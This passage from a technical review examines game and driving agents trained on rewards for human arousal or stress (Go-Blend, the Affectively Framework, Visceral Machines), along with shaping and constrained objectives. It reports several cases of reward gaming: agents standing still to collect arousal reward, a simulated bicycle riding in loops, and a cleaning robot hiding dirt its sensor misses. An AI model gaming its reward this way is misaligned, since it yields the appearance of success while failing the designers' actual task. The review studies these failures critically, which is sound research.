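Scoring the agents by each other's rewards also suggests that an agent could ignore arousal completely without losing reward. Under the w = 0.75 reward, the agent trained only for points would earn 0.25 × 0.79 + 0.75 × 0.72 = 0.74, the same as the agent trained on that reward. At w = 0.5, the points-only agent would come out slightly ahead, 0.755 to 0.74, though a gap that small is within the variation between runs.

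The figure of 0.92 is rough. Leaving out the untrained random agent cuts the task span to 0.54 and moves the balance to about 0.89. During training, the search also compares two routes to the same cell rather than finished agents, and the spans there could be different. But w = 0.5 would be an even blend only if the affect span were about as wide as the task span, and in these results it is much narrower.

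A designer could train a few trial agents, see what range each reward covers, and rescale by those ranges instead of by the theoretical limits. But rescaling by a tiny range amplifies noise. The affect scores at w = 0.5 have a margin of error of about 0.015, which becomes 0.2 on the new scale when divided by a span of 0.07. Arousal would then have a real influence on the agent's behavior, but much of that influence would be noise. The designer would first need an affect reward that separates good matches from random play.

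### Three ways to reward a match

Barthet, Khalifa and colleagues (2022), in *Play with Emotion*, moved to a harder game, Solid Rally, in which the player races three computer-driven cars. A driver earns a point at each of eight checkpoints per lap, so the study's two laps are worth 16 points. Of the 108 recorded players, the researchers kept only the 27 most skilled, who had all scored 16 in under 90 seconds. The agent's arousal value was now a weighted average over the five most similar recorded moments, which made it less sensitive to one odd report.

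They compared three affect rewards and used each alone, which amounts to w = 1. The similarity reward squares the closeness at each moment, so that large misses cost more:

similarity = (1 − |h − t|)²

Here t is the experts' average arousal at that moment. A miss of 0.1 earns 0.81, and a miss of 0.5 earns 0.25.

The uncertainty reward discounts similarity when the five matching moments disagree. With σ as the standard deviation of their arousal values,

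discounted similarity = similarity / (1 + σ)

The discount is meant to steer the agent towards situations with dependable labels, but its effect is weak. In the experiments, the average σ ranged from 0.12 to 0.17 across agents. For an agent that misses the target by 0.2, lowering σ from 0.17 to 0.12 raises the reward from 0.547 to 0.571, and the agent could gain as much by getting 0.02 closer to the target. A low σ is also weaker evidence of dependable labels than it seems, because the search for matches covers every quarter-second of every recording. Several of the five moments can therefore come from the same person a fraction of a second apart, and their labels would then agree because that player's cursor barely moved. When separate players do disagree, the discount treats a real difference in feeling like a labelling error.

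The confidence reward gives +1 when the agent's value lies within the 95% confidence band around the experts' average, and −1 otherwise. This band shows how precisely the average is known, and it is much narrower than the spread of the experts' individual values. If the 27 experts' values are roughly bell-shaped, only about 30% of them fall inside the band at any moment. An agent that always stayed inside it would be unlike nearly every individual player.

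Each reward and each of two comparison agents had three runs. The trace match in the table is a coefficient that is 1 when two traces coincide and 0 when they are unrelated.

| Agent trained on | Points (of 16) | Arousal trace match | Share of possible cells found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random driving (no training) | 0 | 0.12 | – |
| Game score | 12.33 | 0.11 | 72% |
| Similarity | 11.00 | 0.75 | 82% |
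| Uncertainty | 9.33 | 0.72 | 75% |
| Confidence | 8.00 | 0.61 | 60% |

The trace match separates the agents far better than the affect score did in Endless. Random driving scores 0.12 and the similarity agent scores 0.75, so here the agents did learn to follow the rises and falls in the experts' arousal.

They also drove differently. The similarity agent took corners well, averaged 33 units per second and spent 32% of its time off the road, where cutting across the grass can help. Its arousal value peaked in the loop, where the car drives upside down. The confidence agent was slower, at 25 units per second, and spent only 16% of its time off the road. Barthet and colleagues suspect that its all-or-nothing reward is the cause, since a near miss scores no higher than a distant one and the search gets little guidance. The confidence agent did stay inside the band more often, about 77% of the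 time compared with about 67% for the similarity agent. An agent trained only to maximise arousal scored 3 points and spent 60% of its time off the road, perhaps because players had marked their own mistakes as tense.

The similarity agent's 11 points are surprising because it received no reward for points. A likely explanation is that the experts drove at similar speeds and reached the loop at about the same time, so their average arousal trace peaks there. An agent can match that peak only if it is in the loop at that moment, so it has to keep up with the experts.

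### Does affect improve exploration?

The neurologist Antonio Damasio proposed that emotion helps people make decisions. Barthet and colleagues make the broader claim that their study validates his hypothesis in games, because affect-driven learning improves exploration.

To test this, they trained agents purely for points and used affect only to choose which saved state to explore from next. Under uniform selection, every state in the archive is equally likely to be chosen. Roulette-wheel selection makes a state's chance proportional to its similarity reward, so the search starts more often from routes that match the experts' arousal. Another version also divides that reward by the square root of one plus the number of earlier visits, to stop the search returning to the same states.

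| Choice of next state | Points (of 16) | Share of possible cells found |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 12.33 ± 0.53 | 71.7% ± 2.2 |
| Roulette wheel | 13.33 ± 0.53 | 73.0% ± 3.1 |
| Roulette wheel with visit counts | 12.67 ± 0.53 | 72.4% ± 2.3 |

The shares of cells found overlap almost completely, so there is no sign that affect made the search reach more of the game. The difference in points is one checkpoint. Points are whole numbers, and the published averages and margins fit only one set of results: 12, 12 and 13 for uniform selection, and 13, 13 and 14 for the roulette wheel. A random split of those six scores between the two methods would put the roulette wheel this far ahead 3 times in 20. The ± 0.53 is also too narrow, since the usual correction for three runs would widen it to about 1.4.

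*TopoExplore* (Carlson, 2026) also changes only how Go-Explore selects states. It adds a term that favours the edges of areas the search has gone around but not entered. In tests on 189 artificial worlds not used for tuning, it found the goal in 167, compared with 152 for plain Go-Explore. In 16 worlds only TopoExplore succeeded, and in one only plain Go-Explore did. Go-Blend's three runs on one racetrack can't support as strong a claim.

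The stronger evidence for affect comes from the first experiment, where the similarity agent found 82% (± 10) of the possible cells and the score agent 72% (± 2), but these margins of error just overlap. The two rewards also differ in frequency. The similarity reward gives feedback every quarter of a second, while the game gives at most 16 points in 90 seconds and none between checkpoints. Any frequent reward related to good driving might help in the same way.

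Arousal in this game is related to good driving. *PREFAB* (2026), a study of ways to collect self-reports with less effort, found that changes in arousal in Solid Rally correlate with changes in score (0.44) and lap (0.38). An agent that follows the arousal trace therefore gets a weak but continuous signal about progress. A fair test would include an agent that matches the experts' speed at each moment, and another that matches arousal traces shifted to the wrong times. If the agent using the real traces beat both, the traces would contain information about more than pace. Without such controls, the result could mean either that affect helps or that it substitutes for a missing progress reward.

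In either case the link to Damasio is loose, because his hypothesis is about how people's own emotions guide their choices, whereas the agent looks up other people's reports. The program would run the same way if the numbers measured something else.

### Whose arousal the agent copies

Barthet and colleagues mention that agents trained on the arousal of weaker players did not learn to drive well. Barthet, Khalifa and colleagues (2022) report those experiments in *Generative Personas That Behave and Experience Like Humans*. They sorted the 108 players of Solid Rally into four groups by how they drove and trained agents to imitate each group. The task reward here measures how closely the agent's score follows the group's average score over time, so an agent that imitates beginners should drive like a beginner. The table gives final points over two laps.

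| Group | Players | Human average | w = 0 | w = 0.5 | w = 1 (arousal only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 30 | 14.00 | 13.33 | 14.33 | 4.33 |
| Intermediate | 19 | 16.00 | 14.00 | 14.67 | 2.67 |
| Advanced | 32 | 16.00 | 13.67 | 13.67 | 7.00 |
| Expert | 27 | 16.00 | 15.00 | 14.33 | 11.00 |

Agents trained on arousal alone drove competently only when the arousal came from experts. The 11.00 and its margin are identical to the similarity agent's in *Play with Emotion*, which used the same reward formula and an expert group of the same size, so it is safer to treat them as one finding. Barthet and colleagues think the expert-trained agent did better mainly because experts finished sooner, so agents that imitated them had less time and had to find faster routes. The result may therefore not mean that experts' feelings contain more useful information. The agent trained on beginners'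 arousal never explored the second lap.

That agent did worse on affect than random driving. It had settled on a short route that ended before the time limit. As in Endless, random driving scored high on affect for all four groups, because a flat target is easy to match by accident and the groups' average traces stay close to 0.5 for most of the race.

Studios want such agents to stand in for human testers, but the trained agents matched the players' scores much better than their driving style. The agents spent 13% to 22% of their time in collisions, while the human groups spent 5% to 7%.

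Another difficulty with the grouping is that people who drive alike may not feel alike. In *Closing the Affective Loop via Experience-Driven Reinforcement Learning Designers*, Barthet, Branco and colleagues (2024) grouped the players by arousal as well as score and found two kinds of expert. Arousal climbed throughout the race for the "excited experts", but for the "unexcited experts" it rose sharply at the start and then fell, perhaps because the track had become familiar after one lap.

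Averaging the two patterns hides both. If half the experts go from 0.3 to 0.7 and the other half from 0.7 to 0.3, their average stays at 0.5, and an agent that copied it perfectly would match none of them. Even perfect labels wouldn't fix this, because the problem is using one target for people who differ.

### Tracks designed for a feeling

In the 2024 study, the agent designs a racetrack instead of driving on one. It adds one piece at a time, aiming to produce a chosen pattern of arousal in one of these groups of players. It uses the same archive method, with half-built tracks as the saved states and straights, turns, ramps and loops as the actions. A simple computer-controlled car then drives three laps. Every three seconds, an affect model compares the car's situation with the recordings and predicts whether arousal would be rising or falling. The closer these predictions are to the target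 pattern, the higher the agent's reward.

The results below are the share of moments when the predicted direction matched the target, averaged over ten runs. The baseline placed track pieces at random.

| Player group and target | Random pieces | Trained designer |
|---|---|---|
| Excited experts, rising arousal | 50.7% | 75.9% |
| Excited experts, falling arousal | 89.2% | 98.1% |
| Unexcited experts, rising arousal | 89.8% | 97.4% |
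| Unexcited experts, falling arousal | 35.8% | 53.4% |

Training helped in every case. The two highest figures, 98.1% and 97.4%, are for targets that random tracks already met about 90% of the time, much as the random player did in Endless. So the more informative results are the gains of 25 points for raising excited experts' arousal and 18 points for lowering unexcited experts' arousal.

In the model, excited experts' arousal is easy to lower and hard to raise, even though it rose steadily in the recordings. Barthet and colleagues write in their introduction that players with strongly rising arousal are harder to calm, but their results table contradicts this. They suspect that the computer-controlled car skews the predictions for both expert groups because it drives about as well as a beginner. It accelerates constantly and doesn't try to avoid other cars.

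No live players drove the tracks, which were scored only by the affect model. All of the model's recordings come from a single track layout, so its predictions for other layouts are extrapolations. A score of 98% means that the designer did well according to those predictions. The designer may have found tracks that would calm people, or tracks on which the model is wrong, and the results don't show which. Barthet and colleagues accept that it "remains to be seen" whether human feedback would confirm the predictions.

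A test with people would settle that. If the designer then kept learning from their reports, it would be affecting the people whose feelings it learns from, instead of working from recorded feelings.

More recent work has tended to take up only one half of Go-Blend, either the game-playing agent or the arousal model. *Providing Rapid Design Feedback for 3D Obstacle Course Games* (2026) uses Go-Explore to test game levels, without any affect reward. The 2026 study by Pinitas and Katsifis predicts players' arousal in Endless, Solid Rally and Shootout but does not train agents on it. *Affectively Framework* (Barthet, Gallotta and colleagues, 2024) combines the two by turning three of the games into training environments in which the agent's observations include estimated arousal, so it can take arousal into account when choosing an action.

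## Game agents paid for raising arousal: the Affectively experiments

In the Affectively Framework of 2024, Barthet and colleagues rewarded agents for raising arousal, not for matching a human arousal trace as they had before. They also replaced Go-Explore with a standard learning algorithm that can't return to saved states. The agents trained on arousal alone scored no points in any of the three games. In one game, an agent whose reward gave equal weight to points and arousal also scored no points.

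### Three games and a reward every three seconds

All three games come from AGAIN, and a session lasts at most two minutes. The games rarely award points, so the researchers added smaller, more frequent rewards to help the agents learn.

| Game | Points | Added to the task reward in training |
|---|---|---|
| Pirates (platform game) | 10 per coin, 20 per power-up, 460 at most | 0.1 for each step spent moving right, −5 for dying |
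| Heist (first-person shooter) | 20 for each of 25 enemies | 1 for entering a new area, −1 to 1 for how directly the agent faces the nearest enemy |
| Solid Rally (racing game) | 1 for each of 24 waypoints over three laps | Speed multiplied by how directly the car points at the next waypoint |

The agent receives an affect reward every three seconds. The program averages the game variables over the latest three-second window, pairs the result with that of the previous window, and finds the five most similar transitions in the players' recordings. Each transition is labeled by whether the player's arousal rose or fell. The reward is the share of the five in which arousal rose, weighted toward closer matches. It is 1 if arousal rose in all five, 0 if it fell in all five, and about 0.5 if they were roughly evenly split. The reward is 0 at every step between windows.

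The learning algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which is widely used. The agent plays for a while with its current policy, estimates which actions turned out better than expected, and makes those actions more likely. PPO limits the size of each update so that a short run of good luck doesn't change the policy too much. Because the agent gathers experience only by following its current policy, an agent that finds reward close to the start soon spends most of its time there and gathers little experience of anything else.

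Barthet and colleagues trained one agent for each combination of game and affect weight, using three weights, for one million steps with the algorithm's default settings. They expected the agents trained on an equal mix of task and affect reward to behave most like a person, because they assumed that people play both to win and to enjoy themselves. Each agent then played 30 test sessions. In the table, "score" is the share of the maximum points and "affect" is the average affect reward per window.

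| | Pirates: score | Pirates: affect | Heist: score | Heist: affect | Solid Rally: score | Solid Rally: affect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.080 | 0.578 | 0.027 | 0.594 | 0.007 | 0.397 |
| Human players | 0.476 | 0.501 | 0.461 | 0.496 | 0.795 | 0.496 |
| w = 0 (task only) | 0.278 | 0.508 | 0.108 | 0.518 | 0.413 | 0.416 |
| w = 0.5 | 0.000 | 0.827 | 0.045 | 0.581 | 0.653 | 0.385 |
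| w = 1 (arousal only) | 0.000 | 0.863 | 0.000 | 0.850 | 0.000 | 0.592 |

In Pirates, the equal mix produced an agent that stood almost still near the start and never picked up a coin. In its first 50 training sessions, it had gone further into the level and once reached a score of 0.106, but it soon settled in the opening area, where the players' arousal had climbed steeply.

In Solid Rally the same weight had the opposite result. The score rose from 0.413 to 0.653, and affect fell from 0.416 to 0.385, the lowest value in that column, though the fall is within the margin of error. The rise in score is much larger than the published margins of about 0.05, but these cover only the variation between sessions played by the same trained agent. PPO can give quite different results when training starts from a different random seed, so with one agent per condition, the rise could be due to the affect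 reward or to chance. Barthet and colleagues say the task reward in this game was richer and overpowered the affect reward. That could explain why the mixed agent drove like the task-only agent, but not why it scored higher.

### A rise that never has to end

A player's arousal can't keep rising without sometimes falling. AGAIN's labels count only changes of at least 10% of a session's range, so arousal can rise at most ten times before it has to fall. One steep fall can make room for several small rises, so rises and falls need not be equally common, but the human averages of about 0.50 show that they roughly were.

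The affect model has no such limit, because it scores each pair of windows separately, with no record of earlier ones. If an agent stands in the same place, the model receives much the same input every three seconds and gives much the same output. A two-minute session has about 40 windows, and the model could report a rise in all of them, which no player's trace could contain. If we read the Pirates agent's 0.827 as the share of windows with a rise, it had about 33 rises and 7 falls, while the human average of 0.501 would be about 20 of each.

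This would happen even if every label were accurate. The players' arousal probably did rise in the first seconds of Pirates, as the game got going. The fault is mainly in the objective, which rewards the agent each time it repeats a moment like those when players became more excited. The way the researchers processed the labels makes this worse. They discarded all transitions in which arousal was stable, so the model can't predict "no change", which is probably the right prediction for a character standing still.

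The random agents' scores support this diagnosis. These agents tended to get stuck early and then produced the same arousal values until the session ended. As a result, they scored 0.578 in Pirates and 0.594 in Heist, higher than the human players, but 0.397 in Solid Rally, where they got stuck in a less rewarding place.

The affect reward also never drops below zero, so extra windows can only add to the total. If reaching the exit in Pirates ends the session, an agent that finishes early gives up the affect reward it could have collected in the remaining time.

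This was less of a problem for Go-Blend's matching reward because its target, the human average, changed during the session. An agent that stayed in one place would match the average at some moments and miss it at others.

### Potential-based shaping

Agents had exploited repeatable rewards long before researchers applied such rewards to arousal. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal and gave it extra reward for moving towards the goal. The agent learned to ride in a loop, collecting the extra reward on each lap.

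Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe from this. The designer first gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives, on top of the task reward,

shaping reward = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. The agent gains when it moves to a state with a higher potential and loses when it moves back.

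For example, an agent in a game might walk back and forth between two situations, a calm one with an arousal of 0.2 and a tense one with an arousal of 0.6. The potential is the arousal, and γ is 0.9.

| Move | Reward for rises only | Shaping reward |
|---|---|---|
| Calm to tense | 0.4 | 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.34 |
| Tense to calm | 0 | 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.42 |
| Whole loop, with the second move discounted | 0.4 | 0.34 − 0.9 × 0.42 = −0.038 |

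With a reward for rises only, each trip round the loop earns more reward, so the agent should keep walking. With the shaping reward, the agent loses 0.038 on each trip. It would lose the same 0.038 by staying in the calm situation for two steps (0.02 at the first step and 0.018 at the second), so it has no reason to prefer the loop.

The same holds for any route. When one adds up the shaping rewards along it, each potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the two cancel. After T steps only the ends are left:

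total shaping reward = γᵀΦ(last state) − Φ(first state)

As Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) explain in *Calculus on MDPs*, the agent doesn't choose where it starts, and in a long enough session the discount shrinks the final state's potential to nothing. Shaping therefore changes every policy's return by the same constant, without changing their order. For sessions that end after a fixed time, Bahrpeyma (2026) notes in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the potential should also be zero at the end, since otherwise an agent could gain reward by finishing in an exciting place. He adds that, contrary to a common misreading, single steps in a loop can still earn a positive shaping reward, although the loop as a whole can't produce a net gain.

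The affect model in the Affectively Framework could not serve as a potential without changes, because it labels transitions and could label every step of a circular path as a rise in arousal. Even if each fall were penalized as much as each rise is rewarded, the agent in Pirates would still collect a large net reward by standing still. Shaping needs an arousal level for each situation, like the one that Go-Blend's model estimated from the nearest recordings. Devlin and Kudenko extended the shaping result to potentials that depend on the time step, so a designer could let the potential of a situation fall over the session to account for habituation.

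The framework's task rewards have similar loopholes. In Pirates, an agent earns 0.1 for each step to the right and loses nothing for a step to the left, so it could move back and forth and collect the bonus indefinitely. The task-only agent didn't do that, but it rushed through the level and sometimes ignored coins, which Barthet and colleagues attribute to this bonus. In Heist, looking straight at an enemy for 20 steps earns as much as shooting one. The researchers attribute the low scores there to the game's complicated controls, but the bonus for looking at enemies could be another reason.

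Shaping doesn't suit anyone who wants agents that seek excitement. It leaves the order of policies unchanged, so the best policy for points plus shaping is the best policy for points. Wiewiora showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several common algorithms, the shaping reward has the same effect as starting the agent with different estimates of how good each situation is. Affect then only influences how fast the agent learns. Learning could be faster if arousal tends to be high on the way to success, as it may be for expert drivers in Solid Rally, and slower if arousal is high at the start of Pirates.

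Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward can change the best policy in some environments. So a designer who wants affect to change the agent's final behavior must give up this guarantee and look for loops another way.

### Did the search fail as well?

The agents trained on arousal alone (w = 1) stood around because they could earn the same reward repeatedly. They scored higher on that reward than people did, with 0.863 against 0.501 in Pirates. Barthet and colleagues call the affect reward deceptive and suggest that an algorithm with better exploration, such as Go-Explore, would probably improve the agents' behaviour. But a deceptive reward draws an agent away from something that would earn more, and playing the game properly would probably have earned less. Better exploration might only have led the agents to stand somewhere that earned even more.

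At w = 0.5 the picture is different. One can score every row of the results on an equal mix by averaging its score and its affect:

| | Pirates | Heist | Solid Rally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human players | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| w = 0 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| w = 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.52 |
| w = 1 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| Random actions | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.20 |

Human play scores higher on this quantity than every trained agent in all three games. Agents that maximised it would have scored at least as high as people, so the search seems to have failed as well as the objective. In Pirates and Heist, the agents trained on the equal mix even score lower on it than the agents trained on arousal alone. The gap in Heist is large, at 0.31 to 0.43, so PPO missed a policy that it found easily under another reward.

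A better search would help only up to a point, because at high affect weights the objective itself favours the wrong behaviour. Standing near the start scores higher than human play once the weight exceeds about 0.57 in Pirates and Heist, and about 0.89 in Solid Rally.

This comparison has a serious weakness, because the agents were trained on different quantities from those in the table. Their task reward included the bonuses and used a different scale, and they received the affect reward once per window rather than as an average. The human affect values also come from the players' own traces, not from the affect model, which might have produced different values for the same sessions.

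The scale of the task reward could by itself reverse the result in Pirates. The researchers normalised this reward by its extreme values. If that meant dividing by 20, the points for a power-up, a typical player's score of about 219 becomes 11. The player earns another 20 from affect, which averages 0.50 over 40 windows, for a total of 31. The agent that stands still collects no points but earns 33 from affect. The bonus for moving right would add something to the player's total, so the two are close. On this scale, the Pirates agent may have found nearly the best policy available to it, and the failure would lie in the weighting of the rewards rather than in the search.

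### The proposed repairs

Barthet and colleagues attribute the poor results to short training, an untuned algorithm, and an affect reward that was sparse and followed the clock rather than events in the game, which may have confused the agents. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a set of test problems with several objectives, also includes cases where an agent fails to reach the best values of the objective with the sparser reward. But sparsity can't be the whole explanation, since in Pirates the sparse affect reward prevailed over the task reward.

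One of their proposals is to repeat the latest affect reward at every step until the next one arrives. This would end the sparsity but multiply the total. An agent that acts ten times a second would receive 30 times as much affect reward for the same three seconds, and at w = 0.5 the Pirates agent would have even less reason to move. The designer would have to divide the reward by 30 to keep the balance. Their other proposal for the timing is a window that moves along with the game, which would tie the reward more closely to what the agent has just done.

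They also plan to let agents learn from selected groups of players, such as experts, which helped in their earlier work on Solid Rally. This might remove some unhelpful labels, but an agent could still repeat a moment at which the experts' arousal rose. Of the fixes they mention, returning to rewards for imitating a human trace addresses that problem most directly.

Another option is to change when the rewards are combined. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) tested an agent that had to reach a goal without touching lava. When the researchers added the rewards together, a lava penalty with a weight of 0.01, the smallest they tried, was enough to make the agent avoid lava almost completely. When they scored each attempt on each reward separately before applying the weights, the agents reached the goal more often and the results varied less between training runs. This could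 keep either reward from dominating the other in Pirates or Solid Rally, although the agent could still earn the affect reward repeatedly.

Closing a loophole also does not teach the agent the task. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, built a small world in which a cleaning robot can carry dirt to a bin or hide it under a rug, and its sensor can't tell the difference. Trained on the sensor alone, the robot hid dirt and delivered none. A second robot was trained with a fixed penalty for hiding dirt or failing to deliver it, and half of each batch of its training data came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. It avoided the rug but delivered only two of the four pieces. The first robot had no demonstrations, so the improvement can't be attributed to the penalty alone. The experiment used only one room layout.

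### What a weighted sum can miss

Suppose that repeatable rewards and weak search were both solved. A weighted sum can still pass over the policy that a designer wants. Imagine an agent with three ways to play:

| Style | Task reward | Affect reward |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient | 1 | 0 |
| Thrilling | 0 | 1 |
| Balanced | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The balanced style scores 0.45 at every affect weight w. The efficient style scores 1 − w and the thrilling style scores w, so at least one of them always scores 0.5 or more. The balanced style is therefore never the best at any weight, even though neither of the others beats it on both task reward and affect. A designer who tries many weights will see the agent jump from one extreme to the other and may conclude that no compromise exists.

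The Pareto front is the set of policies that can't improve on one objective without losing on the other. Weighted sums can reach every point on a front that bulges outwards, but only the ends of one that curves inwards, as in this example. Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, tested this in a game where a submarine looks for treasure and the more valuable treasures lie further away. They trained agents with 11 different weights and repeated the experiment ten times. The results depended heavily on the shape of the front, and the methods often lost good compromises they had found earlier in training.

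The Heist results follow a similar pattern. Barthet and colleagues describe the equal mix as more balanced, with a score of 0.045 and affect of 0.581. On the published numbers, this agent matches or beats the task-only agent only if w is at least 0.5, and beats the arousal-only agent only if w is below about 0.14, so it is not the best of the three at any weight. It is a poor compromise because it barely outscored the random agent, but a good agent in the same position between the extremes would have the same problem.

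An agent can also choose its style at random. If it plays efficiently in half of its sessions and thrillingly in the other half, it averages 0.5 on both rewards and beats the balanced style. *Learning Pareto Set for Multi-Objective Continuous Robot Control* (2024) relies on a proof by Lu and colleagues that the set of achievable averages has no inward curves when all stationary policies are allowed, and concludes that weighted sums can find the whole front. This is right for average results, but a studio that wants an agent to stand in for a player needs every session to be reasonably skilful and exciting, and an agent that alternates between two extremes never produces such a session.

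Other formulas can select the balanced style. Chebyshev scalarisation, which Shah and Jeewa also tested, measures how far a policy falls short of the best possible value on each objective and tries to minimise the largest shortfall. In the example, with equal weights, the balanced style falls short by 0.55 on both rewards, while each of the others falls short by 1 on one of them. But such a formula applies to session totals and can't be split into a reward for each step, which most learning algorithms need. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes attempts to build such formulas into PPO, where working around this problem made the training signal too noisy.

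### Affect as a minimum

A designer can also stop trading one reward against the other and set a minimum:

maximise the task reward, subject to affect ≥ c

With the minimum set at c = 0.4, the balanced style wins in the example, because the efficient style is not exciting enough and the thrilling style scores nothing on the task. The minimum must apply to every session. If it applies only to the average, an agent can meet it by playing efficiently 60% of the time and thrillingly 40% of the time, and earn 0.6 on the task.

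Setting a minimum for affect also removes any benefit from exceeding it. In Pirates, if the minimum were 0.5, an agent would gain nothing by standing still to raise affect from 0.5 to 0.86. Among the trained agents, the best choice would be the task-only agent, with a score of 0.278 and affect of 0.508. The same minimum works badly in Solid Rally, where only the arousal-only agent reaches it, with a score of zero, and the human players miss it by 0.004. The designer has to know what level of affect good play produces before choosing c.

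A minimum doesn't remove the loophole either. Suppose c is 0.6 in Pirates and an agent plays like a person, with affect of 0.50. It can make up the difference by standing in the opening area, where affect is 0.863, for about 33 seconds of the two minutes and then playing normally. This does less damage than before, but the agent still meets its target with excitement that a player who stood still would be unlikely to feel.

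The usual way to train with such a limit is a Lagrangian method, which adjusts the weight automatically. The program raises the weight on affect while the agent falls short of the minimum and may lower it once the agent meets it, so nobody has to guess the right weight in advance. However, the method still uses a weighted sum at every moment and enforces the limit only on average, so it doesn't by itself solve the problem of inward curves.

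Heating and cooling in office buildings provides a direct test, with people's comfort standing in for affect. In *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?*, Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues (2026) trained PPO agents to save energy and carbon while keeping rooms within a comfortable temperature range. They calculated comfort from temperature and did not ask occupants how they felt. They compared a fixed weight on discomfort, a Lagrangian weight, and projection, which replaces each action with the nearest one that a model of the building predicts will keep the room comfortable. In the table, the first number is the discomfort loss and the second is the total loss, both in thousandths per step, and lower is better.

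| Training steps | Fixed weight | Lagrangian weight | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | 5.7 / 49.9 | 2.2 / 46.6 | 0.10 / 43.7 |
| 1.2 million | 10.1 / 48.7 | 0.6 / 37.8 | 0.12 / 40.0 |
| 3 million | 21.2 / 47.1 | 1.6 / 28.0 | 0.13 / 57.2 |

The agent with the fixed weight never learned to keep people comfortable, although the weight was high enough. Chen and colleagues estimated that each unit of comfort took about 0.15 units of energy and carbon, and its weight in the reward was 0.6, so the best policy under that reward would have met the requirement. PPO didn't find it in three million steps, three times as many as the Affectively agents had. The researchers suspect the signal was too diluted because all the rooms in a building shared a single reward. The Lagrangian method may have succeeded because it kept raising the weight, which reached 19 to 30 times its original value within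 the first 400,000 steps. Projection kept people comfortable from the start but later became worse at saving energy, and the researchers have not identified why. They had only two training runs per method beyond 400,000 steps, all in one simulator.

Their results also show that a weighted sum is the better choice when comfort is worth less than it costs, because a strict limit then wastes energy. When the researchers lowered the value of comfort to 0.006, a controller with a suitable fixed weight did 28% better than one with a strict limit. Both controllers planned with a model of the building instead of learning by trial and error.

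A fixed weight was also hard to transfer. The weight that worked best on the training buildings did 3.9% worse than the strict limit on 48 new buildings, because keeping people comfortable takes more energy in some buildings and climates than in others. A cruder form of this problem appeared in the Affectively experiments, where the same weight of 0.5 left one agent standing at the start of Pirates and another driving round the track in Solid Rally. Requiring a minimum level of affect would avoid the need for a new weight in each game, but the affect model's values would have to mean the same thing in every game.

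## A driving agent paid for low predicted stress: Visceral Machines

The game agents' affect reward came from what players said they had felt. In *Visceral Machines*, McDuff and Kapoor (2018) instead recorded the pulse in drivers' fingers and trained a simulated car to do a driving task while keeping predicted stress low. The added reward made the car learn faster and crash less. It is much less clear that the reward measured how the drivers felt.

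### From a fingertip to a reward

When people are startled, afraid or anxious, the body diverts blood from the fingers to the muscles and vital organs. Each heartbeat then pushes less blood into the fingertip, so an optical sensor there records a smaller pulse wave.

McDuff and Kapoor, both at Microsoft Research, asked four licensed drivers to find their way out of a maze of walls and ramps in the driving simulator AirSim. Each drove for about 20 minutes with a pulse sensor on one index finger. The researchers scaled the pulse height in each recording to between 0 and 1, and trained a neural network to predict it from the driver's view of the maze. In one recording, the driver swerves around an obstacle and hits a wall, and the pulse shrinks for about 15 seconds, starting before the collision.

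The affect reward is the network's prediction, which is close to 1 for views it links with a full, relaxed pulse and close to 0 for views it links with a pinched pulse. Nobody has to wear a sensor while the car learns, because the network needs only the camera image. Like the players' arousal traces, the pulse recordings are fixed before training begins.

The paper uses λ for the task weight, so the affect weight w is 1 − λ. McDuff and Kapoor favour a λ of 0.25, which means an affect weight of 0.75.

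They trained the car with a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the return that each available action would bring in the current situation. They used three tasks:

| Task | Task reward |
|---|---|
| Speed | The car's speed at each step |
| Distance | The straight-line distance from the start at each step |
| Goal | 10 for reaching the goal |

In all three, a collision ended the episode with a task reward of −10.

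### Fast learners and a car that barely moves

McDuff and Kapoor averaged ten training runs for each setting. In every task, a suitable mix of the two rewards raised the task reward faster than either reward did alone. The best weight varied by task but was in the middle of the range, and they give w = 0.75 as an example. The benefit was mainly in learning speed. They add that agents with lower affect weights did the task better but needed longer training.

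As in Go-Blend, a reward's weight can differ a lot from its actual influence. If distance enters the formula in metres, then when the car is 20 metres from the start, the distance term adds 0.25 × 20 = 5 to the mixed reward at each step, while affect can never add more than 0.75. In the goal task, the task reward is zero at almost every step, so the same weight gives affect far more influence.

Since a collision ends the episode, the researchers used episode length to measure caution. When affect had a high weight in the reward, episodes became long early in training, but when it dominated, the car barely moved. The game agent in Pirates also stood still, but the arousal predicted for it was impossible, whereas sitting in a parked car really is calm. The prediction may therefore be good here, and the fault is in an objective that gives the car no reason to go anywhere.

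### A warning before the crash

The affect reward helped partly because it came at every step and began to fall before a collision. DQN moves its estimate of an action's value towards the reward that follows plus the discounted value of the best next action. When the car first hits a wall, the −10 reward therefore mostly changes the estimate for the last action before the crash. The estimates for earlier actions change only as the agent replays or repeats the approach, so it may take many crashes to learn that it made the mistake at the corner.

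Suppose instead that the predicted pulse falls from 0.8 to 0.3 as the car turns towards the wall. At w = 0.75, the mixed reward drops by 0.375, even if the car never hits anything. The agent therefore gets feedback soon after the action that caused the danger.

A second possible explanation does not involve stress. The affect reward is never negative, and a crash cuts it off. If the network always predicted 0.5, regardless of stress, then at w = 0.75 the car would receive 0.375 for each step it survived, while the crash penalty would count for 0.25 × 10 = 2.5. Seven more steps without a crash would add more reward than avoiding the penalty. A constant reward could therefore teach the car to be cautious, and could also teach it to stay parked, but McDuff and Kapoor did not test one.

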